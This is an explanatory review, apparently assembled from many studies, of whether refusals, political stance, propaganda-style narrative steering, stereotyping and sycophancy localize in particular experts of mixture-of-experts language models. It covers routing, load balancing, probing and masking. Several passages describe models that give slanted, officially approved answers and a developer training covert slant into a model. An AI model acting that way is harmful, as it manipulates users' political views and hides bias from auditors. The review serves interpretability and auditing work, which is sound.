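# Whether political and value-laden behaviour localizes in particular experts of mixture-of-experts language models

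## How mixture-of-experts models work, and what localization would mean

A mixture-of-experts model is a neural network that contains many small sub-networks, called experts, and runs only a few of them on each piece of input. *The Evolution of Mixture-of-Experts Architectures in Large Language Models* (Li, 2026) traces the idea to 1991. *Outrageously Large Neural Networks* (Shazeer, Mirhoseini and colleagues, 2017) applied it to language models in its sparse form, in which experts the network does not select use no computation. Mixture-of-experts has since become the usual design for large language models. *Polysemantic Experts, Monosemantic Paths* (Ye, Yuan and Sharkey, 2026) reports that the ten top-ranked models with disclosed architectures on the benchmarking site Artificial Analysis were all mixtures of experts.

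Language models decline some political questions, slant their answers to others, repeat stereotypes and agree with users who are wrong. Because mixture-of-experts models have separable parts, researchers can ask whether these behaviours depend on a few identifiable experts or on the whole network. To localize a behaviour is to find a small set of components on which it depends. Most of the direct evidence dates from 2025 and 2026 and comes from open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. Much of it measures a stand-in for political behaviour, such as refusal or the moral tone of a sentence.

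### From a token to an expert

A language model cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It represents each token as a long list of numbers, called the hidden state, and passes that list through a stack of layers. OLMoE-1B-7B, a small research model from the Allen Institute for AI, has 16 layers and hidden states of 2,048 numbers. Each layer contains an attention block, which brings in information from earlier tokens, and a feed-forward block, which processes each token separately. Each block adds its output to the hidden state rather than replacing it, so information from an early layer can reach much later ones. The model uses the final hidden state to compute a probability for every possible next token.

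In a dense model, every parameter of a layer processes every token. A mixture-of-experts layer replaces the single feed-forward block with N of them, called experts, and a router that selects k experts for each token. All tokens still use the same attention block, so if a refusal depends mainly on information that attention moves between tokens, examining the experts will not reveal its source.

The router is usually just a table of numbers with one row per expert. Write $h$ for the hidden state that enters the layer's experts, $w_i$ for the router's row for expert $i$, and $E_i$ for the expert itself. The version that Jiang, Sablayrolles and colleagues (2024), in *Mixtral of Experts*, give for Mixtral, an open-weight model from the company Mistral, comes to this:

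$$s_i = w_i \cdot h$$

$$S = \text{the } k \text{ experts with the highest scores } s_i$$

$$g_i = \frac{e^{s_i}}{\sum_{j \in S} e^{s_j}} \ \text{ for } i \in S, \qquad g_i = 0 \ \text{ otherwise}$$

$$h' = h + \sum_{i \in S} g_i \, E_i(h)$$

Suppose a layer has four experts, k is 2, and the scores for some token are 2.0, 1.0, 0.5 and -1.0. The router selects experts 1 and 2. Since $e^{2.0}$ is about 7.39 and $e^{1.0}$ about 2.72, their weights are 7.39/10.11 and 2.72/10.11, or roughly 0.73 and 0.27. The layer adds 0.73 times the output of expert 1 and 0.27 times the output of expert 2 to the hidden state. Experts 3 and 4 do not run for this token, even though expert 3's score was close to expert 2's.

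Models vary in how they compute the weights. *Towards a Unified Theory of MoE* (2026) describes models that apply the softmax (exponentiate, then divide by the total) to all four scores and then rescale the selected two to sum to one, which again gives 0.73 and 0.27. *DeepSeekMoE* (Dai, Deng and colleagues, 2024) omits the rescaling, so the weights would stay at 0.61 and 0.22. The model in the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) converts each score separately to a value between 0 and 1 and then rescales the selected two to sum to one, which would give about 0.55 and 0.45. All of these methods select experts 1 and 2, so a log of which experts ran would be identical for all of them, even though expert 2 accounts for nearly half of the result in one model and about a quarter in another.

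The cutoff is sharp, so if expert 3's score rises from 0.5 to 1.1, it displaces expert 2 entirely. Shazeer and colleagues wrote of "theoretically scary discontinuities", though they had not seen them cause trouble. Sharp cutoffs also complicate masking, which means removing an expert's contribution to see what behaviour changes. Papers describe two different experiments as switching an expert off. One sets the output of expert 1 to zero, which leaves expert 2 at weight 0.27 and puts no expert in expert 1's place. The other bars expert 1 from selection, so expert 3 is selected and the weights become 0.62 for expert 2 and 0.38 for expert 3.

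Routers hold a tiny share of a model's parameters, 0.018% in the larger of the models that *Load Balancing Mixture of Experts with Similarity Preserving Routers* (2025) describes. They also respond to very little of the hidden state. Each expert's score is the dot product of the hidden state with one row of the router, so anything in the hidden state at right angles to all the rows has no effect on selection. Ye and colleagues use this to split the hidden state exactly into a part that can influence the router and a part that cannot. OLMoE has 64 experts per layer, so at most 64 of the hidden state's 2,048 dimensions can affect the choice. Political information can therefore pass through a layer without affecting which experts run there.

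### Scale, shared experts and load balancing

Designers have moved towards more and smaller experts because this allows more combinations for the same computation. In an example from Dai and colleagues, choosing 2 experts from 16 allows 120 combinations, while splitting each expert into four and choosing 8 from 64 allows 4,426,165,368. Qwen3-30B-A3B, an open-weight model from Alibaba that many routing experiments use, selects 8 experts from 128 (*When Are Experts Misrouted?*, 2026). A later model in the same family, Qwen3.5-397B-A17B, has 512 experts per layer (*What Broke & Why*, 2026).

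| Model | Experts per layer | Selected per token | Shared experts | Possible selections per layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixtral 8x7B | 8 | 2 | 0 | 28 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 32 | 4 | 0 | 35,960 |
| OLMoE-1B-7B | 64 | 8 | 0 | 4.4 billion |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 128 | 8 | 0 | 1.4 trillion |
| Qwen3.5-397B-A17B | 512 | 10 | 1 | about 310 quintillion |

Those 1.4 trillion sets are for a single layer, and Qwen3-30B-A3B has 48 layers. It has 6,144 experts and runs 384 of them on each token. A token's route, which some papers call an expert path, is the list of experts selected for it across all layers. Nobody can test every route, so researchers either test experts one at a time or study only the routes that real text produces. Testing experts one at a time could miss a behaviour that depends on an unusual combination of them.

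The table's fourth column covers shared experts, which process every token regardless of what the router selects. Dai and colleagues introduced theirs because ordinary experts tended to learn the same common knowledge, which one always-on expert could hold for all of them. The design is optional. Qwen3 dropped the shared experts of the previous generation (*Qwen3 Technical Report*, 2025), and Qwen3.5 brought one back. Because a shared expert has a selection rate of 100% on every subject, routing statistics cannot show what it contributes to political behaviour, such as a refusal or a slanted answer. Researchers can find that out only by examining or removing the expert itself.

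Load balancing is a training device. Left alone, Shazeer and colleagues observed, a router converges on the same few experts: the favoured ones receive more training, so they improve faster, so the router selects them still more. To prevent this, developers commonly add a penalty to the training objective:

$$L = N \sum_{i=1}^{N} f_i \, P_i$$

Here $f_i$ is the fraction of tokens that the router sends to expert $i$, and $P_i$ is the average probability it assigns to that expert. With four experts and one selected per token, an even spread gives a penalty of 4 × 4 × (0.25 × 0.25) = 1. If the router sends every token to expert 1 with probability 1, the penalty is 4. *Demons in the Detail* (Qiu, Huang and colleagues, 2025) shows that the batch over which developers compute this penalty matters a great deal, because balancing within a handful of texts makes it harder for experts to specialize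 in particular subjects.

DeepSeek-V3 balances load mainly by a different method. It adds a small bias to each expert's score, used only to select experts, and after every training step it lowers the bias of overloaded experts and raises that of underused ones. In the earlier example, the four experts had squashed scores of 0.88, 0.73, 0.62 and 0.27. A bias of 0.2 on expert 3 raises its score to 0.82, above expert 2's 0.73, so expert 3 runs instead, though its weight still comes from the original 0.62. An expert's selection can therefore reflect load balancing as well as the content of the text. Li also cautions that an even load does not show that the experts have specialized in anything useful.

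### Seven behaviours that pass for one

The word "political" covers too much. Ask four models about Tiananmen Square in Chinese, reports Frank (2026), in *Detection Is Cheap, Routing Is Learned*, and one produces party propaganda, one gives factual answers, one makes things up and one deflects. Simple classifiers could tell from the hidden states of all four that the question was a sensitive one. At least seven behaviours need separating:

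1. Recognizing a sensitive topic: the model's internal activity differs between a question about Tiananmen Square and a matched question about, say, the Kent State shootings. Nothing need follow in the answer.
2. Taking a stance: the model expresses positions on contested questions, and the positions form a pattern.
3. Refusing: the model declines to answer.
4. Narrative steering: the model answers, fluently and without refusing, in a slanted or officially approved way.
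5. Stereotyping: the model attributes traits to a person because of the person's group.
6. Moral judgment: the model evaluates an act as right or wrong.
7. Sycophancy: the model changes its answer because the user has stated a belief.

*The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (Aldahoul, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) offers a usable definition of stance. It treats a model's ideology as a relatively stable pattern of expressed positions, much as political scientists place legislators by their votes, and makes no claim about inner belief. It compares 43 models with American legislators, judges and voters, and finds that models which look moderate overall often hold strongly liberal positions on some topics and strongly conservative ones on others. If a model's overall leaning is a sum of opposed positions, there may be no single leaning to locate in particular experts, only separate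 positions on topics such as guns and taxes.

Refusal and narrative steering can move in opposite directions. Frank followed one model family over three generations and found that refusals of politically sensitive questions fell from 25% to zero while steering rose to the top of the scoring scale. An experimenter who masks an expert, counts fewer refusals and announces less censorship may have produced a more fluent propagandist. Scoring steering is harder than counting refusals, too: Frank's automated judges flagged political evasion two to three times as often as human raters did. (Frank also uses the word "routing", but for the learned link between recognizing a topic and responding to it. It has nothing to do with selecting experts.)

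Stereotyping and moral judgment each have their own literature and proxies. Jiang and colleagues report that Mixtral scored 56.0% on BBQ, a set of hand-written questions targeting social biases such as those about age, religion and race, against 51.5% for the dense model Llama 2 70B. These scores are evidence about stereotyping, but not about views on policy questions such as inheritance tax. *Output Dilution* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) uses 240 pairs of sentences, one morally loaded and one neutral, and tests whether a classifier can tell them apart from a model's activations. This is closer to measuring whether a model recognizes moral content than how it judges that content. The models had no chat training and were not asked for a verdict.

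### Four tests of localization

Suppose someone claims that a behaviour "lives in" expert 37 of layer 12. The claim could mean any of four things.

An expert is selective for some content if the router selects it more often for that content than for matched content without it. Routing sensitivity is broader and means any measurable change in which experts run when the content changes. A property is decodable from an expert if a simple classifier, called a probe, can predict it from the expert's activations. An expert is necessary for a behaviour if removing the expert removes the behaviour, and sufficient if activating it produces the behaviour where it would not otherwise occur.

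An expert could pass some of these tests and fail the others. Suppose a model refuses questions about Tiananmen Square in Chinese, and a researcher compares those questions with harmless ones in English. An expert that processes Chinese characters will look highly selective for the sensitive topic, because only the sensitive questions are in Chinese. A probe will probably be able to read the topic from the expert's output too, because the hidden state that enters the expert already contains it. But removing the expert will make the model's Chinese clumsier without stopping the refusals, and activating it on a harmless question will not cause a refusal.

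An expert can also be sufficient for a behaviour without being necessary, or necessary without being sufficient. Suppose a refusal appears whenever some signal in a later layer exceeds 1, and two experts, Y and Z, both feed that signal. If each adds 1.2, activating Y alone on a neutral question causes a refusal, so Y is sufficient. It isn't necessary, because Z is enough when Y is removed, and a search that only removes experts one at a time would miss both. If each adds 0.6, removing Y stops the refusal but activating Y alone does nothing, so Y is necessary but not sufficient. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024) makes the same point with logic gates and notes that both arrangements can occur in real transformers, where backup components are common enough to matter.

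In OLMoE, moral content is decodable from nearly every expert, but almost no expert is selective for it. Reblitz-Richardson's probes could tell moral from neutral sentences with more than 75% accuracy in 1,020 of the 1,024 experts, while the router's largest preference for moral text at any expert was 1.8 percentage points. The probing experiment bypassed the router and ran all 64 experts in each layer on the same input, including experts the router would not have selected, so part of what the probes found was presumably information already in the input.

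Decodability is the easiest of the four to demonstrate and to overrate. Frank trained classifiers on hidden states of up to 4,096 numbers from 48 prompts, and they reached 100% accuracy on political content. They also reached 100% on food versus technology and on randomly shuffled labels, because a classifier with so many dimensions and so few examples can fit any labels. On held-out examples, accuracy was about 50% for shuffled labels and 73 to 100% for real ones. More data does not entirely solve the problem, because a probe can still owe much of a high score to memorization. *Response-Relevant Information Is Not Sufficient for Neural Training-State Equivalence* (2026) recounts a case where probes scored 97.5% on a real linguistic task and 91.9% on a control task whose labels were random for each word.

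Even a sound probe shows only that information is present. Elazar and colleagues argued this in *Amnesic Probing* (2020), where they deleted a property from a model's representations and measured the effect on its predictions. They found that how well a probe could read a property was not correlated with how much the property mattered to the task. *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (2025) lists four checks in order: whether the model contains the information, whether removing it lowers performance, whether removing it lowers performance more than removing the same amount of random information, and whether putting it back restores performance.

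Any study that masks experts should include the comparison with random removal. If an expert is needed to produce coherent sentences, removing it will stop refusals along with the model's other coherent output. Zeroing a component also puts the network into a state that did not occur in training, a risk that the software library *reward-lens* (2026) notes for its own version of the method. Either kind of damage is easy to mistake for evidence that the removed component is specifically needed for refusal.

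Tests of sufficiency can also mislead, because an intervention can make certain words more probable without changing the text the model writes. In *What MoE Routing Controls*, Athmaram, Rao and Ma (2026) forced tokens in Qwen3-30B-A3B onto the experts typical of words about money. The probability of money words rose to 3.6 times the level under a random route, but the generated text contained no more of them than before. For political behaviour, the generated text matters most, so the useful standard is controllability, meaning how far changing routes or experts changes the behaviour in that text without wider damage.

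The measure of importance can also change the answer. *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?* (2026) looked for neurons specific to Chinese and to English in 17 models. By one common measure, Chinese-specific neurons appeared in all 17, while English selectivity was indistinguishable from zero in 12. A different measure reversed the asymmetry. Language is about as obvious as any property of text, and political stance is subtler, so a finding about stance that rests on one measure deserves less trust than one about language.

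### What localization would give an overseer

Localization would give auditors less to inspect. If ten of the 6,144 experts in Qwen3-30B-A3B accounted for political refusals, an auditor could concentrate on that 0.16%, compare those experts between versions and watch for changes. *The Expert Strikes Back* (2026) argues that a whole expert can serve as an interpretable unit, because neurons inside experts respond to fewer unrelated things than neurons in dense models and the router limits which tokens reach each expert. Reblitz-Richardson writes that localization would also make it possible to edit a model by deleting an expert, retraining it alone or modifying the router. If moral features spread evenly over all experts, however, the same paper says that expert-level analysis would add complexity without improving on dense-model methods.

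Such a list could be especially useful for political behaviour. In a randomized experiment by Aldahoul and colleagues, people who discussed a policy issue with a model moved towards its position by 3.5 percentage points on average. Models instructed to argue one side accounted for that effect; the researchers detected none from models left to converse naturally. Deliberate slant is therefore the most important kind to catch, and a developer could train it into a model without leaving any instruction for an outsider to read.

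Localization might also allow edits with few side effects. The main alternative, activation steering, adds or removes a direction in a model's internal activations and typically acts on every token. Masking one expert directly affects only the tokens that the router would have sent to it. Under even balancing, an expert in Qwen3-30B-A3B processes 8/128 of all tokens, or one in sixteen. Very few of those tokens would come from text about a particular political topic, such as Tiananmen Square. An edit to an expert is therefore targeted only if it leaves the model's behaviour on the other tokens intact.

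## What experts specialize in on ordinary text

An expert can specialize in politics only if the router sorts text by subject, or by something close to it. In a January 2024 paper, Jiang and colleagues looked for this sorting in Mixtral. They ran text from The Pile, a public collection that keeps its sources separate, through the model and counted how often each of the eight experts in a layer was used for each source. Within the first layer, a middle layer and the last layer, the counts were nearly the same for scientific papers in LaTeX, biology abstracts and philosophy papers. Only a set of synthetic maths problems had slightly different counts.

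The patterns that did appear were closer to grammar. The word "self" in Python code often went to one expert, as did "Question" in English. Indentation in code always went to the same experts, particularly in the first and last layers. Neighbouring tokens also tended to share an expert. With eight experts, two consecutive tokens would have the same first-choice expert 12.5% of the time by chance, but the actual rate was about 14% in the first layer and 24 to 28% in the middle layer. A thousand tokens from one political speech therefore provide much less evidence than a thousand independent observations, and treating them as independent overstates the certainty of a routing count.

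Mixtral's eight experts are too few to divide up everything people write about, so it was not a strong test. In *RouterInterp*, Lasy, Cai and Ayonrinde (2026) repeated the count on GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight OpenAI model with 32 experts per layer, using about 10 million tokens from 16 subsets of The Pile. For each expert and subset, they divided the subset's share of the expert's tokens by its share of all tokens. A ratio of 1 means no specialization. If experts specialized by subject, most ratios would be near 0 and a few would be very high. Some experts had high ratios for code or scientific papers, but most ratios were close to 1.

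However, the subsets mostly group text by source. Political text is spread across web pages, legal documents and many other sources, so an expert used more often for it could still show ratios near 1 for every subset.

### Word senses and routes

Olson, Ratzlaff and colleagues (2025), in *Semantic Specialization in MoE Appears with Scale*, tested whether routers respond to meaning. They took about 1,000 pairs of sentences that share a word. The word has the same sense in both sentences of some pairs and different senses in others, as "party" does in a sentence about an election and one about a birthday. They prompted DeepSeek-R1 and two sizes of Mixtral to define the word in each sentence, then counted the experts used for both sentences. A router that responded only to spelling would give the same overlap for both kinds of pair.

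Because the models have different numbers of experts, they rescaled the overlap:

$$\text{score} = \frac{\text{observed} - \text{expected}}{\text{maximum} - \text{expected}}$$

DeepSeek-R1 selects 8 of 256 experts in a layer, so two random selections share 8 × 8/256 = 0.25 experts on average. Two sentences that share four experts score (4 − 0.25)/(8 − 0.25), or about 0.48. In the smaller Mixtral, two random selections share 0.5 experts on average, and two sentences that share one expert score 0.33.

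Overlap was lower in all three models when the senses differed. The gap was widest in the middle layers, and it was wider in DeepSeek-R1 than in Mixtral. Olson and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot tell whether the difference between these two models comes from DeepSeek-R1's training or simply from its larger number of experts (256, compared with Mixtral's 8).

This is good evidence that context changes routing, but weak evidence that experts specialize by subject. Two sentences that use "party" in different senses also differ in their other words, and attention mixes those words into the hidden state before it reaches the router.

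A further experiment by Olson and colleagues does not establish their conclusion that experts specialize by thought process. They used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites a hidden state as a few active features out of many thousands, each of which ideally stands for one recognizable thing. In text that DeepSeek-R1 wrote while working on a simulated laboratory puzzle, one feature was active on "Wait", "probably", "bet" and similar words. Experts 133 and 136 were each among the five most common experts for eight of the ten tokens they list. But experts 89 and 138 also recur in that list, and the word most associated with both of them was "reactor", the object of the puzzle. Without knowing how often each expert runs on the rest of the text, we can't tell whether an expert specializes in expressing doubt or is simply used often.

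Ye and colleagues argue that researchers should study a token's whole route through the layers instead of single experts, because routes are much easier to interpret. They followed 500 instances of the colon through the 48 layers of Qwen3-30B-A3B, and the routes differed depending on whether the colon belonged to Python code, introduced a clause or separated hours from minutes. In GPT-OSS-20B, they grouped tokens that had the same top expert in each of nine consecutive middle layers. One group contained "overseas" and two Chinese words for it, and another contained Adidas, McDonald and the Chinese name of Lenovo.

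Some of this tidiness is to be expected. With 32 experts and nine layers, there are about 35 trillion possible sequences of experts and only some 10 million tokens, so any tokens that match at every layer must be very alike. The grouping across languages is more impressive, since the English and Chinese words for "overseas" have no characters in common. Even so, grouping brand names together is very different from grouping text on a subject such as politics. A paragraph about an election contains names, dates, numbers, verbs of speech and punctuation, and on this evidence each would follow its own route.

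### Experts with narrow jobs

*The Expert Strikes Back* offers the most optimistic view of single experts. It first compares their neurons, the individual numbers an expert computes on the way to its output, with those of dense models. It does this with k-sparse probing, which trains a classifier to detect a concept from only k neurons, with k from 1 to 64. A concept that can be detected from one neuron is more localized than one that takes dozens.

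Across 12 models and 58 concepts, one neuron in the best expert often did nearly as well as many neurons, while single neurons in dense models did much worse. OLMoE-1B-7B did better than the dense OLMo-7B, even though OLMo-7B uses seven times as many parameters per token. Mixtral uses a quarter of its experts on each token, and its neurons were less clear-cut than those of Qwen3-30B-A3B, which uses a sixteenth.

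The comparison somewhat favours the mixtures. For each concept, the paper keeps the best result from any layer and, in a mixture, from any expert. This means it can search 1,024 experts for a good neuron in OLMoE, but only one feed-forward block per layer in a dense model. The probes for each expert also use only tokens that the router has already sent to it, which the paper acknowledges is a first round of sorting. The concepts are parts of speech, LaTeX, code and types of natural text, so it is still a guess that mixtures have cleaner neurons than dense models for political ideas.

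The paper then labels whole experts. For each one, it finds the 20 passages where the expert's weighted output is largest, and a language model writes a one-sentence description of the expert's role. The roles are narrow and varied. An expert in layer 15 of OLMoE closes brackets in LaTeX, and another in OLMoE completes the rules of role-playing games. One in layer 44 of Qwen3-30B-A3B responds to the nesting of provinces, counties and districts in Iran. The closest to a subject specialist is expert 3 in layer 4 of OLMoE, which runs mostly in legal and patent documents and raises the probability of words such as "inventor".

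If that picture is right, an auditor who looks for a politics expert is looking for too broad a specialization. The auditor is more likely to find an expert that completes officials' titles, or one that continues the stock phrases of party communiqués.

To check that the labels describe real effects, the paper tested 30 OLMoE experts on new sentences written from the labels alone. In most cases the expert was the largest contributor to the target word or among the top eight. OLMoE runs eight experts per token, so an expert needs little more than to be selected to rank in the top eight. On sentences written for other experts, the expert did not run in 80% of cases, but an evenly used expert would not run on 87.5% of tokens anyway. The test is better evidence that the labels predict when experts are selected than that the experts do what the labels describe.

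### A few experts that run on everything

Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Specialization*, report that the most-used experts are nearly the same for different subjects, such as law and chemistry. They gave OLMoE, Qwen3-30B-A3B and the smaller DeepSeek-V2-Lite the questions in MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 school and professional subjects, which they merged into nine areas. For each layer and area, they listed the k experts with the highest average weight. They compared two lists by dividing the number of experts on both by the number on either, so two lists of eight that share seven experts score 7/9, or 0.78. The average across areas was about 0.87 in every model.

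The paper calls the recurring experts a standing committee. A member must rank in the top k in more than 80% of the areas and have the best available combination of high and steady rank. Committees have one to five members. They received 61 to 71% of the routing weight in the three layers that the paper highlights for DeepSeek-V2-Lite, and 51 to 67% in Qwen3-30B-A3B. In OLMoE their share was 30 to 44% in the highlighted layers and as low as 14.5% elsewhere, although the paper describes a majority for all three models. Committee members were reliably active on words such as "Which", "Suppose" and "the", while technical terms went to many different experts.

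For these numbers, Wang and colleagues recorded routing only at the last token of each prompt. Multiple-choice prompts usually end with the same few characters whatever the question is about, so similar routing is to be expected. The committees also change with the number of experts OLMoE selects. When the researchers reduced that number from eight to six, only 39% of the original members remained on the committee, and at four, only 17% did.

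Even a small committee of experts that run on most text complicates research on political behaviour. An expert that runs constantly on political prompts may run just as often on other text, so researchers have to compare the two to show that it is used more on political text. In masking experiments, removing a heavily used expert will do more general damage than removing one at random, so the random comparison should use experts that process about as many tokens.

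### Superposed specialization

Lasy and colleagues note that text contains far more fine-grained topics and constructions than a layer has experts, so every expert must handle many of them. They call these small categories micro-domains, such as anatomy, diseases and medical procedures within medicine. Under the domain specialization hypothesis, an expert's micro-domains all belong to a single subject, while under the superposed specialization hypothesis, they have little to do with one another.

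One of the two reasons they give to expect the jumble is interference. Features of election results and of opinion polls are often active on the same token, so an expert that handled both would have to keep their signals apart. Features of election results and of knitting patterns are almost never active together, so one expert can use the same neurons for both with little risk of confusing them. A router that minimizes interference will tend to group unrelated features and spread related ones across experts.

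The other is load balancing, the training penalty on uneven use of experts. Suppose developers apply the penalty over a batch that contains only a few documents, all about elections. To lower the penalty, the router has to spread election text over all the experts, so it cannot learn to send that text to one of them.

Falke, Anastassacos and colleagues (2026) give controlled evidence on this argument in *MoE Routing Testbed*. They trained small models on Wikipedia in eight languages with different scripts, using 32 experts and selecting four per token, so that each language could have four experts to itself. They then varied the number of stretches of text over which they balanced the use of experts, from 1 to 64. When they balanced over one, using experts more evenly directly reduced specialization. When they balanced over more, the models could use experts more evenly and also specialize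 more, and the models predicted text better. The method of balancing made little difference. The finding held in a model 35 times larger.

So the load-balancing argument applies only to some models, depending on how much text the load is balanced over during training, which developers don't always publish. Lasy and colleagues note that OLMoE trained on large batches of four million tokens and that OpenAI has not reported the batch size for GPT-OSS. Falke and colleagues point out that many training frameworks balance only over the text on a single device, which may be one sequence, so knowing that a model used large batches isn't enough to determine whether the argument applies.

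The same experiments suggest that a pure subject expert would be a bad design. When Falke and colleagues forced every token of a language to that language's experts, the models predicted text worse than models that learned their own routing. The best results came from forcing only the most distinctive half of the tokens and letting the router assign the rest. Digits, punctuation and names appear in text in every language and on every subject, and political text has no script of its own to distinguish it.

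To test their hypothesis, Lasy and colleagues took features from sparse autoencoders and estimated how much each one helped to lift an expert's score above the selection cutoff. They kept the 20 most predictive features for each expert. A language model described each feature in words, and they sorted the descriptions into about 50 clusters by similarity of meaning. Then they counted how many clusters an expert's 20 features occupied. If each expert had one subject, the answer would be 1. If features fell at random into 50 equal clusters, it would be

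$$50\left(1 - \left(\tfrac{49}{50}\right)^{20}\right) \approx 16.6$$

The average was 11.3 in layer 20 of GPT-OSS-20B and 10.8 in the last layer of OLMoE. One randomly chosen expert in GPT-OSS-20B responds to words for bruises and other injuries, to code and scientific notation, to the last syllables of brand names, and to diodes and resistors.

An expert on a single subject would probably have features in several clusters rather than one. A politics expert, for example, could have features for elections, courts, legislation and diplomacy, and with 50 clusters these might well count as four. An average of 11 is still hard to reconcile with a single subject. The chance figure of 16.6 assumes clusters of equal size. Unequal clusters would lower it, so experts may be closer to random than the gap between 11 and 16.6 suggests.

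The method also assigns each feature to only one expert. If election news helps to select five experts, it appears on one expert's list and other features fill the remaining four lists, which could make those four experts look more miscellaneous than they are. These limitations don't make it plausible that each expert has a single subject, but they do leave it uncertain how coherent experts are.

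### An expert that fires on election coverage

If an expert in Qwen3-30B-A3B ran on 40% of the tokens in election coverage, most people would call it the election expert. That rate is more than six times the 6.25% for an evenly used expert in this model.

Suppose election coverage makes up 0.5% of the text the model processes. Out of a million tokens, 5,000 are election coverage, and the expert runs on 2,000 of those. It runs on 62,500 tokens in total, so election coverage makes up 3.2% of the tokens it processes. The other 60,500 might come from chess notation, cooking quantities and the ends of chemical names.

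A better router could not make this expert more specialized either, unless it used the expert much less than the others. Even if the expert received every token of election coverage, elections would make up only 8% of its load. When the router uses all experts evenly, each one in this model processes 6.25% of the text, so none can specialize entirely in a subject that makes up less than that.

If this expert's activation were used to detect election text, about 97% of the detections would be false. Masking the expert would affect 30 times as many unrelated tokens as election tokens, and it would miss 3,000 of the 5,000 election tokens because they don't pass through this expert. If the expert ran more often after an update to the model, the cause could be that it now processes more election tokens or that recipes were added to the training data.

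The expert's name could also depend on how the auditor found it. An auditor who found it using political prompts would call it the election expert. Another, starting from the passages where its output is largest, might call it the chess expert and not think to test it on politics.

Even the 2,000 election tokens don't show whether the expert responds to political slant. A table of results, a fair summary and propaganda all count as election coverage, and the expert could process them identically. Lasy and colleagues argue that an expert is unlikely to have only one role, though they do not deny that it can matter for a language, a task or a safety refusal.

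### Experts linked to a language

Language is the exception to much of this, which complicates political research. Studies of censorship often compare Chinese prompts with English ones, so researchers can easily mistake differences in language for differences in politics.

Chen, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Multilingualism in Mixture-of-Experts LLMs*, mapped how Qwen3-30B-A3B routes text in different languages. Languages that are related or have similar writing systems use similar experts. Differences in routing between languages are largest in the early and late layers and smallest in the middle. Ye and colleagues, using another method on six models, also found that information about language affects routing mostly in the first and last layers. They found that this information sits mainly in the part of the hidden state that the router cannot read.

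Chen and colleagues call an expert exclusive to a language when that language accounts for more than a set share of its routing frequency across all the languages tested. They barred each language's exclusive experts from selection, in one part of the model at a time, and measured accuracy on maths problems in that language:

| Language | No masking | Early layers | Middle layers | Late layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
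| Swahili | 54.8% | 6.8% | 48.0% | 20.4% |
| Bengali | 84.8% | 53.6% | 84.0% | 72.4% |
| Chinese | 90.0% | 84.4% | 90.0% | 87.6% |
| English | 92.8% | 92.0% | 92.0% | 94.4% |

Masking the experts of other languages had little effect, so general damage does not explain the collapse in Swahili. English and Chinese have the most exclusive experts of any language group, yet they lost little or nothing. At least in maths, an expert can be highly selective for a language without being necessary for using it competently.

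A search for censorship experts that compares sensitive questions in Chinese with neutral ones in English will therefore find mainly experts that specialize in Chinese, in the early and late layers. In an example from Chen and colleagues, masking such experts in the early layers made the model misunderstand a Chinese prompt, and masking them in the late layers made it mix languages in its answer. A model that misunderstands a question about Tiananmen Square may well stop refusing to answer it. Comparing sensitive and neutral questions in the same language avoids this problem. A preference for sensitive questions among experts in the middle layers is also less likely to be an effect of language, though it could still reflect something other than politics.

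### Where the studies conflict

Several of these findings are compatible even though they seem to conflict. For example, Olson and colleagues found that word sense affects routing in Mixtral, while Jiang and colleagues found no sorting by topic in the same model. A router could separate two senses of "party" and still spread every topic over all eight experts.

The clean neurons in *The Expert Strikes Back* are also compatible with the jumbled experts in *RouterInterp*, because a single expert could have one clean neuron for elections and another for knitting. *Sparsity and Superposition in Mixture of Experts* (2025) found that experts in very small artificial models can dedicate individual neurons to their most important features. Lasy and colleagues reply that this finding concerns how an expert stores its features, while their own claim concerns which features the router sends to it.

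Studies disagree about whether one sentence can describe an expert. *The Expert Strikes Back* reports F1 scores above 0.8 for most experts. F1 ranges from 0 to 1 and is higher when more of the right examples are found with fewer false alarms. Lasy and colleagues reran the paper's labelling method with their own scoring and got 0.38 on GPT-OSS-20B and 0.31 on OLMoE. On OLMoE, a plain list of frequent tokens scored higher, at 0.34, and 19% of the one-sentence labels were so narrow that they scored zero.

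Much of the gap comes from how the examples were chosen. The original test used ten passages where the expert was highly active and ten where it was not, so a judge who always answered "active" would score 0.67. Lasy and colleagues sampled from everything the router sends to an expert and made only 15% of the examples positive, which lowers that judge's score to 0.26. The high scores therefore apply to an expert's strongest activity. Its ordinary activity, which the low scores cover, matters more to an auditor because a slanted answer need not involve any expert at its peak. Longer descriptions that list many features do better, but still reach only 0.49 on GPT-OSS-20B and 0.60 on OLMoE.

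The other real disagreement is over how much subject matter affects routing. *The Myth of Expert Specialization in MoEs* (2026) argues that experts must specialize to avoid becoming duplicates, but that ordinary training gives no reason for their specialties to match human categories. Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries*, find a closer match to those categories. They scored every neuron in six models by how much it contributes on chat, maths, medicine, Chinese text and code, counting both the neuron's activity and the weight the router gives its expert. Among the top 6.25% of neurons in each layer, two samples from the same domain shared 58 to 74%, while samples from different domains shared 15 to 24%.

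Those neurons are spread unevenly over experts that serve several domains. For a given domain, between 13 and 23% of experts held most of the neurons important to that domain alone. In Qwen3-30B-A3B, these experts' share of routing was 26 percentage points higher on that domain than on other domains. This is hard to reconcile with the committee that Wang and colleagues described in the same model, which dominates routing whatever the subject.

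The most likely explanation is that Wang and colleagues used one token from each multiple-choice question, while Zhou and colleagues used whole documents. Zhou and colleagues also found that, even within the same subject or language, the top neurons for multiple-choice questions and for free text overlapped by only 35% on average. A researcher who locates political experts with a multiple-choice questionnaire may therefore find different ones from those that matter when the model writes an essay.

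However, mathematics, code and Chinese are easy to tell apart, and neither study isolates politics. Zhou and colleagues have no political category, and Wang and colleagues merge political science with econometrics, psychology and public relations. None of these experiments tested whether a router separates a political speech about taxes from an economics lecture about taxes, which is a much finer distinction.

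## Moral, political and preference content inside experts

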